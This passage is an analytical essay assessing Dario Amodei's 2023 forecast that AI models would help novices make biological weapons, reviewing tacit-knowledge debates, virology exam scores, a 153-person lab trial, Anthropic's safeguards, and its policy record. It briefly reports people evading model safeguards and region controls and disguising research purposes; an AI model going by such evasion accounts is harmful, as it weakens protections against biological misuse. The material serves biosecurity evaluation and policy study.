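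Titus also thought a false alarm could kill people. If it led Congress to restrict AI in biology, patients might die waiting for drugs that researchers would otherwise have found. This is a fair objection to broad restrictions, but a weaker one to the release tests Amodei wanted, which would mainly have delayed models that failed them.

### Whether advice can replace practice

Casagrande's team had an answer to the argument from tacit knowledge, because its virologist had found 2023 models good at troubleshooting. An LLM that can suggest why an experiment failed gives a beginner some of the help an experienced colleague would, as one of 1a3orn's critics had also argued.

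An LLM that helps a group work out why its experiments fail could save a lot of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes five years, one to find out what to do and four lost to failed experiments before it works. A perfect reference book would save at most the first year. An adviser that also halved the other four would save three years in total. The sceptics' conclusion therefore depends on LLMs being useful only as reference books.

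Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people who need the advice can't tell when it is wrong, and that even correct advice doesn't give anyone the skill to carry it out. The first claim is a little too strong, because a beginner who can't judge an answer can still test it. But testing takes time and materials, and when the experiment fails again, the beginner may not know whether to blame the advice or their own technique. Trained biologists are in a better position, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help them find and fix problems. Her argument is therefore more reassuring about amateurs than about people with laboratory experience.

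Two RAND researchers, however, argue that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge (Brent and McKelvey, 2025, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*). They point to people without formal expertise who completed difficult technical projects, including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011. They also questioned three models from 2024 and found that they could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

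However, explosives aren't alive, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks biology is so unforgiving because it involves living material. The conversations with the models tested the quality of the guidance, not whether a beginner could follow it. Brent and McKelvey are more convincing when they argue that people can describe more of this skill in words than the sceptics allow. The sapphire story supports both sides. The skin oil trick fits in one sentence, which an LLM could pass on if anybody had written it down, but the British scientists needed a year of practice even with that sentence and a demonstration.

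Part of the disagreement is over what "tacit" means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" that the company made with Gryphon. Answering the tacit questions requires knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. But the test is multiple choice, so it covers only knowledge that someone has put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words but complains that analysts treat that part as all of it.

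She was probably too confident about where the boundary lies. When the podcast's host asked whether she would worry about a machine that could tell from looking at a dish of cells whether they were healthy, she doubted that technology could capture such a skill. SecureBio has since built a virology test that covers "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge," and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

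High scores still don't show that a beginner could do the work. Anthropic has accepted that it needs to know more than how well a model "performs on a quiz." *Bio hazards* (2026) reports that beginners in a laboratory trial got no significant benefit from LLMs.

### The specialists who were worried

Other specialists outside the companies took the danger more seriously. A week before Semafor published Montague's doubts, Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins center where Montague worked, testified to a Senate health subcommittee. In *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, Inglesby (2023) called early technical studies he had been briefed on "quite worrying." He thought AI could, now or in the foreseeable future, help someone bring back an extinct virus or create a new one capable of starting a pandemic, and he wrote that the risks clearly needed more study.

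Inglesby sold no AI model, so his concern is useful support for Amodei, though it may not be independent. He attributed the worrying studies to "nongovernmental research teams" without naming them, and Anthropic had been briefing private research institutes that summer. If he had seen Anthropic's results, or Gryphon's, his testimony and Amodei's partly rested on the same evidence. His footnotes cite Amodei's appearance and Anthropic's blog post, but only as examples of companies trying to understand the risk.

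Amodei was accurate in writing that Jason Matheny had "mentioned some similar concerns" to the Senate in March, but Matheny's testimony gives little support to a claim about LLMs. Matheny (2023) mentioned biology twice in his short statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. He listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among several threats, and he recommended more spending on biodefense because AI might help design pathogens more destructive than natural ones. He did not discuss chatbots supplying missing steps to people without training, and he cited no tests. In Titus's terms, his worry was closer to design tools than to chatbots.

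The two camps were closer on what to do about the physical steps. Inglesby wanted Congress to require all buyers of synthetic DNA to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. Titus also wanted stronger screening, and cited Inglesby's testimony in support. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley preferred export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. All of these measures would be worth having even if LLMs turned out not to matter much.

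A year later, it was still unclear which risks mattered most. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), including Inglesby and McKelvey, urged governments to move faster to clarify which ones deserved the most attention.

### What "world-class" leaves out

A senator in 2023 could have found respected specialists on either side, though a few named people can't show how the whole field was divided. Much of their disagreement came from having studied different things. Gryphon's scientists had watched LLMs give good answers, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose doctorate is in economics, had listened to people explain why good instructions had not been enough. Nobody in 2023 had tested whether good instructions would be enough with an LLM's help.

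Amodei's phrase "world-class biosecurity experts" did not reveal this division to the senators, and his remark that everyone Anthropic had recently briefed found the results disquieting made the concern sound nearly unanimous. Casagrande, Inglesby, Titus and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could probably all have met any reasonable standard Blumenthal might have set for testers, but they would have given him different advice about how worried to be.

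## Whether the forecast for 2025 and 2026 came true

Amodei's two to three years ended in July 2026, but his wording makes it hard to say whether he was right. He told the senators there was "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces. In writing, he added that this could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale attack, unless someone put guardrails in place. The forecast has to be narrowed to a more definite claim before anyone can check it.

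### What would count as being right

Amodei claimed that a model without safeguards could supply everything a would-be attacker can't find elsewhere, and that many more would-be attackers would therefore be capable of an attack. He did not predict that anyone would carry one out, so the fact that no terrorist has started a pandemic with a chatbot does not refute his forecast.

Each of these can be true without the next. A model could contain all the relevant information, but its user might still fail in the lab because she keeps killing the cells she is trying to grow. Thousands of people could also be capable of an attack without any of them wanting to try.

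The phrase "substantial risk" also means that a failed forecast would count against Amodei much less than a successful one would count for him. Suppose he meant 30 percent and a skeptic would have said 5 percent. If no model fills in the missing pieces, that outcome favors the skeptic by only about 1.4 to 1, because the skeptic gave it a 95 percent chance and Amodei gave it 70 percent. If a model does fill them in, that favors Amodei by 6 to 1.

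The guardrail condition is a bigger problem because Anthropic and its main competitors did put guardrails on their models. If nothing bad happens, Amodei's supporters can say the guardrails worked, and if something does, they can say the guardrails were too weak. The safety record of ordinary chatbots therefore can't show whether he was right. Most warnings meant to prevent something have this defect, and it isn't a sign of bad faith.

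One way around this is to test a model with its safeguards switched off, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Open-weight models are a more natural test because their users can remove the safeguards. The best experiments used closed models, but their results still apply to open ones to some extent. If an open model released in 2026 is about as capable as the closed models of mid-2025, then tests of those closed models without safeguards show roughly what a model that anyone can now download is able to do.

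Amodei never published his list of "all the missing pieces," for good reason, so outsiders have to judge the forecast by exams, written plans and laboratory work. Laboratory work comes closest to what an attacker would have to do, and it has produced the least alarming results.

### Models that outscore virologists

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one recent model's results, notes that 172 of the questions require images and that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

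*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model answering has to pick out all the true ones to get the question right. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, could use anything except an LLM or a colleague, and averaged about 22 percent.

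In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialties. Claude had also overtaken the experts within a year, according to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). By September 2026 Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58 percent, as reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1. (The two are the same model. Fable is the public version with stricter safeguards, and Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted.)

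These scores are good evidence for something Amodei only asserted in 2023, that LLMs could offer knowledge people can't get from Google. The virologists got most of the questions wrong despite having years of training and access to Google, so o3 was doing more than saving people time searching.

The scores are weaker evidence that a model can supply every missing piece of a weapons project. The test omits the most dangerous material by design. A model that scores 58 percent gets about four in ten questions wrong, and a beginner cannot tell which answers are wrong. The newest Claude models all score between 55 and 59 percent, so the test no longer helps much to distinguish them.

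Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the test, was shocked that a model could do so well at something that seemed to need hands-on experience. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggests that people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because nobody can hold all the scattered pieces in their head without years of practice to connect them. An LLM can hold them all without that practice. If he is right, sceptics like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treated some knowledge as impossible to write down when people had already written it down in many different places.

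Zhang and colleagues then tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with LLMs and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with LLMs or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks.

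The beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four exams that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

That last result shows what kind of help the study measured. When a question has a fixed answer, a philosophy graduate can score well by submitting the model's answer, and she mostly loses points when she overrules it. Passing on an answer isn't enough when working with cells in a lab, because someone has to act on it.

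The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people did the written questions, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found exam questions posted online. The effect is probably too large for these problems to explain. The researchers also found that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. Exam questions are not requests for help with a weapon, but this finding suggests that the safeguards of 2025 left much relevant knowledge accessible.

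### The plans that led to ASL-3

Anthropic asked beginners to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon and had specialists grade them. In March 2025, after finding that even the best plan written with Claude would have failed, the company concluded that its models "cannot reliably guide a novice malicious actor through key practical steps." It also warned that the models were getting closer to the level that would require ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards.

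Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, saying it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background develop such weapons. In its planning trials, people using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet and had far fewer critical failures in their plans.

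Anthropic contrasted this result with RAND's 2023 experiment, which had found no significant difference, and attributed the change to better models. Better models probably explain most of it, but some may be due to refusals, which RAND's teams ran into and Anthropic's participants did not.

Anthropic activated the safeguards 22 months after Amodei's testimony, close to his schedule, but this doesn't establish that his forecast came true. Anthropic's rule was to add the safeguards once it could no longer rule out that the model gave serious help. That could happen because the model really does give serious help, or because the tests have become too easy to show that it doesn't. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It also designed, ran and interpreted the trials, so the decision isn't independent confirmation of its own chief executive's prediction.

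Over the following year, the companies' language became stronger. In December 2025, OpenAI described its model GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices "create severe biological harm," according to Transformer. Early in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities," which no longer sounds like just a precaution. But Anthropic added that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift."

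OpenAI's agreement is some evidence for Amodei's forecast, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and gains nothing obvious from supporting it. But the two companies draw on many of the same specialists and exams, so if those exams overstate what a beginner can do, both companies will make the same mistake.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence about people working in a laboratory comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, at the very start of the period Amodei's forecast covered. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Earlier hands-on studies were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and found no sign of uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well on some fairly basic tasks.

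Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. People in both groups worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

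The participants had to find the methods themselves and choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers made assumptions about this number to decide how many participants they needed, and a separate survey asked biology experts and experienced forecasters for predictions.

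| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

One fewer person succeeded in the group with LLMs than in the group without them, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.759). Everyone had expected LLMs to more than double the success rate.

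So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, an experiment like this would have found a significant difference only about 36 percent of the time. If they had tripled the odds, it would have found one about three quarters of the time.

The other measures lean in favor of LLMs. In the LLM group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 to 62.5 percent, and significant. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

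LLMs probably helped beginners a little, so it would be wrong to conclude that they don't help at all, but a very large effect is unlikely. For the core tasks, the top of the estimated range was 2.35 times the success rate without LLMs. Since 6.6 percent of beginners finished with only the internet, that would mean about 15 percent finishing with LLMs. Even at the top of that range, most beginners would have failed in a fully equipped laboratory with supplies paid for.

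The reasons people failed don't fully support either side of the tacit-knowledge argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half the people without LLMs managed it. Many more got stuck on assembling DNA, which depends on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about this. Bad information was therefore part of the problem, along with a lack of manual skill. The models of mid-2025 had not supplied all the missing pieces, even for a harmless virus. Later models might do better, since wrong answers tend to become less common with each generation.

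Participants with and without LLMs named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The LLM users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while those without LLMs became increasingly convinced that the models would have helped them.

### Why the result lowered some estimates of the risk

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He thought it showed that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from exam scores alone.

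He also gave reasons not to lower the estimates too far. A trial like this measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, and many people are slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40 percent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work. A real group might have months to practice, or use software that others had built on top of the model.

This is a fair point, though the trial gives it only mixed support. Participants who used LLMs more or uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells than those who did so less. Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into a single project.

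Hong and colleagues mention that two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on its advisory board. They had no authority over the design. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group through which Anthropic co-sponsored the study. Companies that had been warning about this danger thus partly funded the trial, and its result did little to support their warning. 1a3orn had asked for this sort of research in 2023, an experiment that could have come out either way.

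The trial's importance also depends on how much a different result would have mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a future repeat in which LLMs made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The simplest reading is that they attribute about a quarter of the risk to the group such a trial studies, since the total doubles if that quarter grows fivefold and the rest stays the same (1.25 + 0.75 = 2). The rest would come from sources such as laboratory accidents and trained people, about which an experiment on undergraduates provides little evidence.

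Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more concerned about sophisticated actors than about novices, and thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than a random person with a grudge. Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that even the previous year's models increased the risk, because they accurately guided users through difficult steps. The Active Site trial shows how much can go wrong between accurate guidance and a finished product, but it doesn't refute their argument. The argument is more convincing when applied to people who already have laboratory experience.

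Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents more of them. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, and almost none of them carry out attacks. If capable people are already common and attacks are still very rare, adding more capable people may raise the risk by less than it seems. But a few unusual people could change that, and there have been too few attacks to estimate how many such people there are.

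### Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models

Righetti wanted a new trial about every six months. Nobody appears to have published another of this size, so the evidence about the second half of the period Amodei forecast comes mostly from developers' tests of their own models.

Amodei repeated his warning in January 2026, in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. In passages that Transformer quotes, he worried about "malicious (but otherwise average) people" being able to use the intelligence of powerful AI. If many such people had an easy way to kill millions, he wrote, "sooner or later one of them will do it." He went further than in his testimony by predicting an attack, though he gave no date and predicted it only if such an easy way existed. He was writing in the middle of the period he had named in 2023, and in these passages he still described the danger as a future one.

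Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. CB-1 is very close to what Amodei forecast in 2023, so whenever Anthropic judges whether a model has reached it, the company is in effect judging whether his forecast has come true.

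| Date | Model | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Could not reliably guide a novice |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Serious help no longer ruled out |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | "On the cusp" of helping novices cause severe harm |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1, judged below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1, judged below CB-2 |

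In June 2026, just before the forecast window closed, Anthropic said that placing Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else," which is the closest the company has come to saying that the 2023 forecast had come true.

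Its September system card is less clear. The summary says that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities," but the detailed section says only that the test results suggest it "may" pass that threshold. The detailed section adds that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes, and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. Amodei's 2023 testimony had the same problem, because the short version was more certain than the long one. The detailed section of the system card is the better guide to what Anthropic found.

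The company now publishes much more of the evidence than it did in 2023. Specialists tested how much Mythos 5.1 helped with catastrophic scenarios and scored it on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts gave it a median score of 2, which means that it saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of the specialists gave it a 4.

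Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant diseases, each worked with an expert in using LLMs. The pairs had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two pairs with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell whose plan was whose, and the best pair without a specialist beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure.

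This suggests that a strong model can close much of the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist, at least on paper. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. But no team tried the task without the model, so the exercise can't show whether they were right.

The model's weaknesses matter most for beginners. Reviewers found guessed figures and calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more. The model's answers also tended to treat practical obstacles as no problem, and changed only when people challenged them. People who knew too little to object missed more of the errors and carried them into their plans. Anthropic suspects that some of these faults were worse in the version without safeguards that its testers used, though it also saw them in the ordinary model.

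A group of Anthropic fellows with scientific and technical training produced plans that were no better than "marginally feasible", and said they had to rely on their own expertise to ask useful questions. So the skills Gryphon's testers had needed three years earlier, knowing which questions to ask and which answers to believe, still made a large difference.

Users may need less of this skill as AI systems do more of the work. People still have to do most of the physical work, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that LLM agents can increasingly do some biological design work that used to require a person who understood the specialized software.

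Anthropic now offers its newest model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version has strong biology safeguards and that organizations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one. The guardrails in Amodei's condition are now much stronger than when he testified, at least for Anthropic's models, so what ordinary users manage to do is an even less useful test of his forecast.

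### The accounts Anthropic blocked

Records of how people use AI models could show whether they are trying to do what Amodei feared. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including research that could have led to biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application that the company's systems blocked. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system.

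McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the people in the five biological cases were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm. Some had got around the controls that block users in certain regions or disguised the purpose of their research. Both are suspicious, though people also do them for other reasons. Over 30 days, the company counted about 35 separate research efforts that gave it some cause for concern.

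That number is hard to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask a chatbot about biology and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce about 1,010 alerts, 99 percent of them about innocent people. Dangerous and useful research often look the same from the outside, so even a very good filter can't determine what someone intends.

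The cases support the specialists who worry more about trained people than about amateurs. These scientists, if they were dangerous, had years of education and were not the newly capable amateurs Amodei warned about. The report also doesn't cover people using open-weight models, because no company can monitor them.

### How each claim turned out

The knowledge claim has mostly held up. By the spring of 2025 a model could answer practical questions that most virologists got wrong even with the internet to help them, and by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was saying that its model offered dangerous capabilities available nowhere else. In 2023 many informed people doubted that this would happen so soon. But the forecast was that models would fill in "all the missing pieces", and the errors that testers found in September 2026 suggest that even the best models still leave some out. Amodei had said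 only that there was a substantial risk of this happening, which was reasonable.

The claim that AI would "greatly" widen the range of capable attackers remains unproven. The one large laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of beginners who could finish the work, and the modest benefit it suggested is much too small to support that claim. However, the trial used models from the first weeks of the period Amodei's forecast covered, and it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The claim is more plausible for people who already have some training, because they can catch the mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested them in a laboratory on a similar scale. Amodei's spoken version, which did not mention guardrails and went beyond technical capability, has less support than his written one.

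Transformer wrote in early 2026 that no attacks involving AI had happened yet, and the cases Anthropic described that September were blocked research requests. Amodei had not predicted any attacks by then, so their absence is not evidence against him. It is also not evidence for him or his guardrails, because biological attacks were already so rare that a few years without one would be expected whether he was right or wrong.

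## Whether Anthropic's later conduct fits its warning

A company's actions can be better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than their Senate testimony, but only for someone who decides beforehand what to look for, because almost anything an AI company does can look either principled or greedy in hindsight.

If Anthropic's leaders believed the warning, they would probably have made sacrifices they could have avoided, and continued even as those sacrifices grew. They would probably also have supported binding rules when a legislature proposed some, and asked for the same things in private as in public. If they gave the warning mainly because it was good for business, they would probably have chosen precautions that were easy or helped sales, and dropped promises before they became hard to keep.

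If Anthropic's warning was self-interested, the way it should have treated later bills depends on the motive. If it wanted regulatory capture, it should have pushed for strict rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. If it disliked being regulated, like most companies, it should have praised regulation in general and resisted particular bills. A critic who switches between these motives can explain both support for a bill and opposition to it.

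### Why build it at all

Amodei gave the senators three reasons for building a technology he considered so dangerous. He said AI could bring profound benefits, such as faster treatments for cancer and cheaper energy. He also argued that if the United States gave up AI, adversaries who did not share American values would gain its power. Finally, he said the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, so a company at the frontier can develop those protections and warn others.

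The benefits are a reason for somebody to build AI, but not for Anthropic in particular, since OpenAI and Google were already building it. They are also at least as speculative as the dangers. The argument about adversaries doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular should build AI either. It also gets weaker as the danger gets worse, because a rival's willingness to build a technology that could cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands is a poor reason to build it first. An American lead over China also does little to stop a terrorist from using an American chatbot.

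The argument about protections is the only one that could justify Anthropic in particular, but it applies poorly to biology. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have "a strong advantage relative to defenders." Anthropic can still learn to keep its own model from helping attackers, and others can copy its methods.

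Amodei has since put more emphasis on setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

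Amodei describes commercial success as part of Anthropic's safety plan. The company would therefore raise billions and try to release the best models whether or not its warning was sincere, so its growth can't show which is true. The useful evidence comes from cases where safety and revenue conflicted.

### The promise to pause

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after the hearing, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Such a promise places little burden on a company until it has to pause. In early 2026, before it had ever paused training under the policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to do so even if its rivals did not. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put more weight on published risk reports and outside review.

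In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the policy had taught Anthropic that fixed rules can age badly. A company that writes a rigid list of requirements for future models is likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that matter very little and miss some of the biggest risks. This is a good reason to revise the list but a weaker one to give up the pause.

Competition explains that change better. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to call for one company to pause immediately on its own, because such a pause would change who led the field without bringing about the wider deliberation that was needed. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. Its leaders may have learned how hard it is to get rivals to slow down, or they may have found the sacrifice too great once they might have to keep the promise.

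Anthropic slowed down a little on its own in November 2026, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced it. He also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

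Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. Outsiders have only his word for what the schedule would otherwise have been. He also announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when a reputation for caution might have been useful. But if his account is accurate, Anthropic accepted a delay that its competitors did not.

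### The price of filters and inspections

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 are the later commitment most directly connected to the biological warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put the cost of their filters at close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. The filters also inconvenience users when they block legitimate questions. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, describes how Claude Fable 5 switches users to an older model if it flags them as possibly planning something harmful.

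Anthropic could have saved money by installing weaker filters, and few customers would have noticed, which is some evidence that its warning was sincere. But businesses may prefer a supplier whose product is unlikely to be linked to terrorism, so the filters could also pay for themselves. OpenAI introduced similar biological safeguards within two months. It may have been following Anthropic's example, or such safeguards may have been becoming an ordinary expense of selling a powerful model.

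Anthropic's decision to offer its first Mythos model only to selected organizations is just as ambiguous. Masnick wrote that it could be seen as either the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution, and that it was probably somewhere in between.

Giving outside evaluators access is harder to explain as marketing. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published in September 2026, committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access without waiting for competitors to do the same. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff members from the evaluator METR had received such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. This access goes much further than the private briefings of 2023.

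METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. In an October review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's own report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Anthropic's choice of METR a month before selling shares to the public suggests that it was not looking for easy praise. But the review covered models acting against their developers' wishes, so it did not check the biological evidence.

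### The first bills that could bind it

In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill was the first serious test of whether Anthropic would support the kind of law Amodei had requested.

Anthropic responded with a public letter asking legislators to greatly narrow the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred, and to rely more on liability afterward. After they amended the bill, Anthropic wrote in a second public letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

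The first letter is hard to reconcile with the mandatory release tests Amodei had asked for in 2023. He has since written that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because legislators might target the wrong risks. Mowshowitz complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic used arguments for "surgical" regulation against a bill that was already remarkably surgical.

The letters are consistent with a company that dislikes being regulated, but they count against the theory of regulatory capture. SB 1047 gave Anthropic a chance to support strict rules that would burden its rivals, but it asked for a weaker bill. It also ended up more favorable to the bill than OpenAI or Meta, as one would expect if its leaders took the danger more seriously.

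In 2025 Anthropic supported another California bill, SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic also supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. It gave up little by supporting these laws because it already published much of this information. But most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does not look like an attack on startups.

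Amodei also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal law. His opposition would have been odd if Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid regulation.

### From urgency to waiting for evidence

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei asked for "an urgent policy response" and urged senators to make policy for where AI would be in two to three years. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he also told them that "private action is not enough." In June 2026 he wrote that legislation drafted in 2023 and 2024 would have run a high risk of being ineffective.

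His essay gives several reasons. Anthropic could see that AI might someday help produce biological weapons, but not exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Regulators often lack the information they need, and a technology's effects can be hard to predict until it is too late to control them easily. A company can revise a voluntary policy that turns out badly, but a law is much harder to change. Most policymakers also judged AI by what it could do at the time, when it seemed no more dangerous than a new consumer app.

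Anthropic therefore decided to seek transparency first. Developers would disclose their tests and report incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write more precise rules. By 2026, Amodei thought it was time for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous AI could be in cybersecurity, not because of the biological risks he had put first in 2023. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and wanted the government to be able to block models that present unacceptable risks.

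These are good reasons for caution about detailed laws, and his experience with Anthropic's own policy makes them more believable. But he already knew in 2023 how immature the science of testing was. The essay does not mention that he had asked Congress for much the same regime three years earlier.

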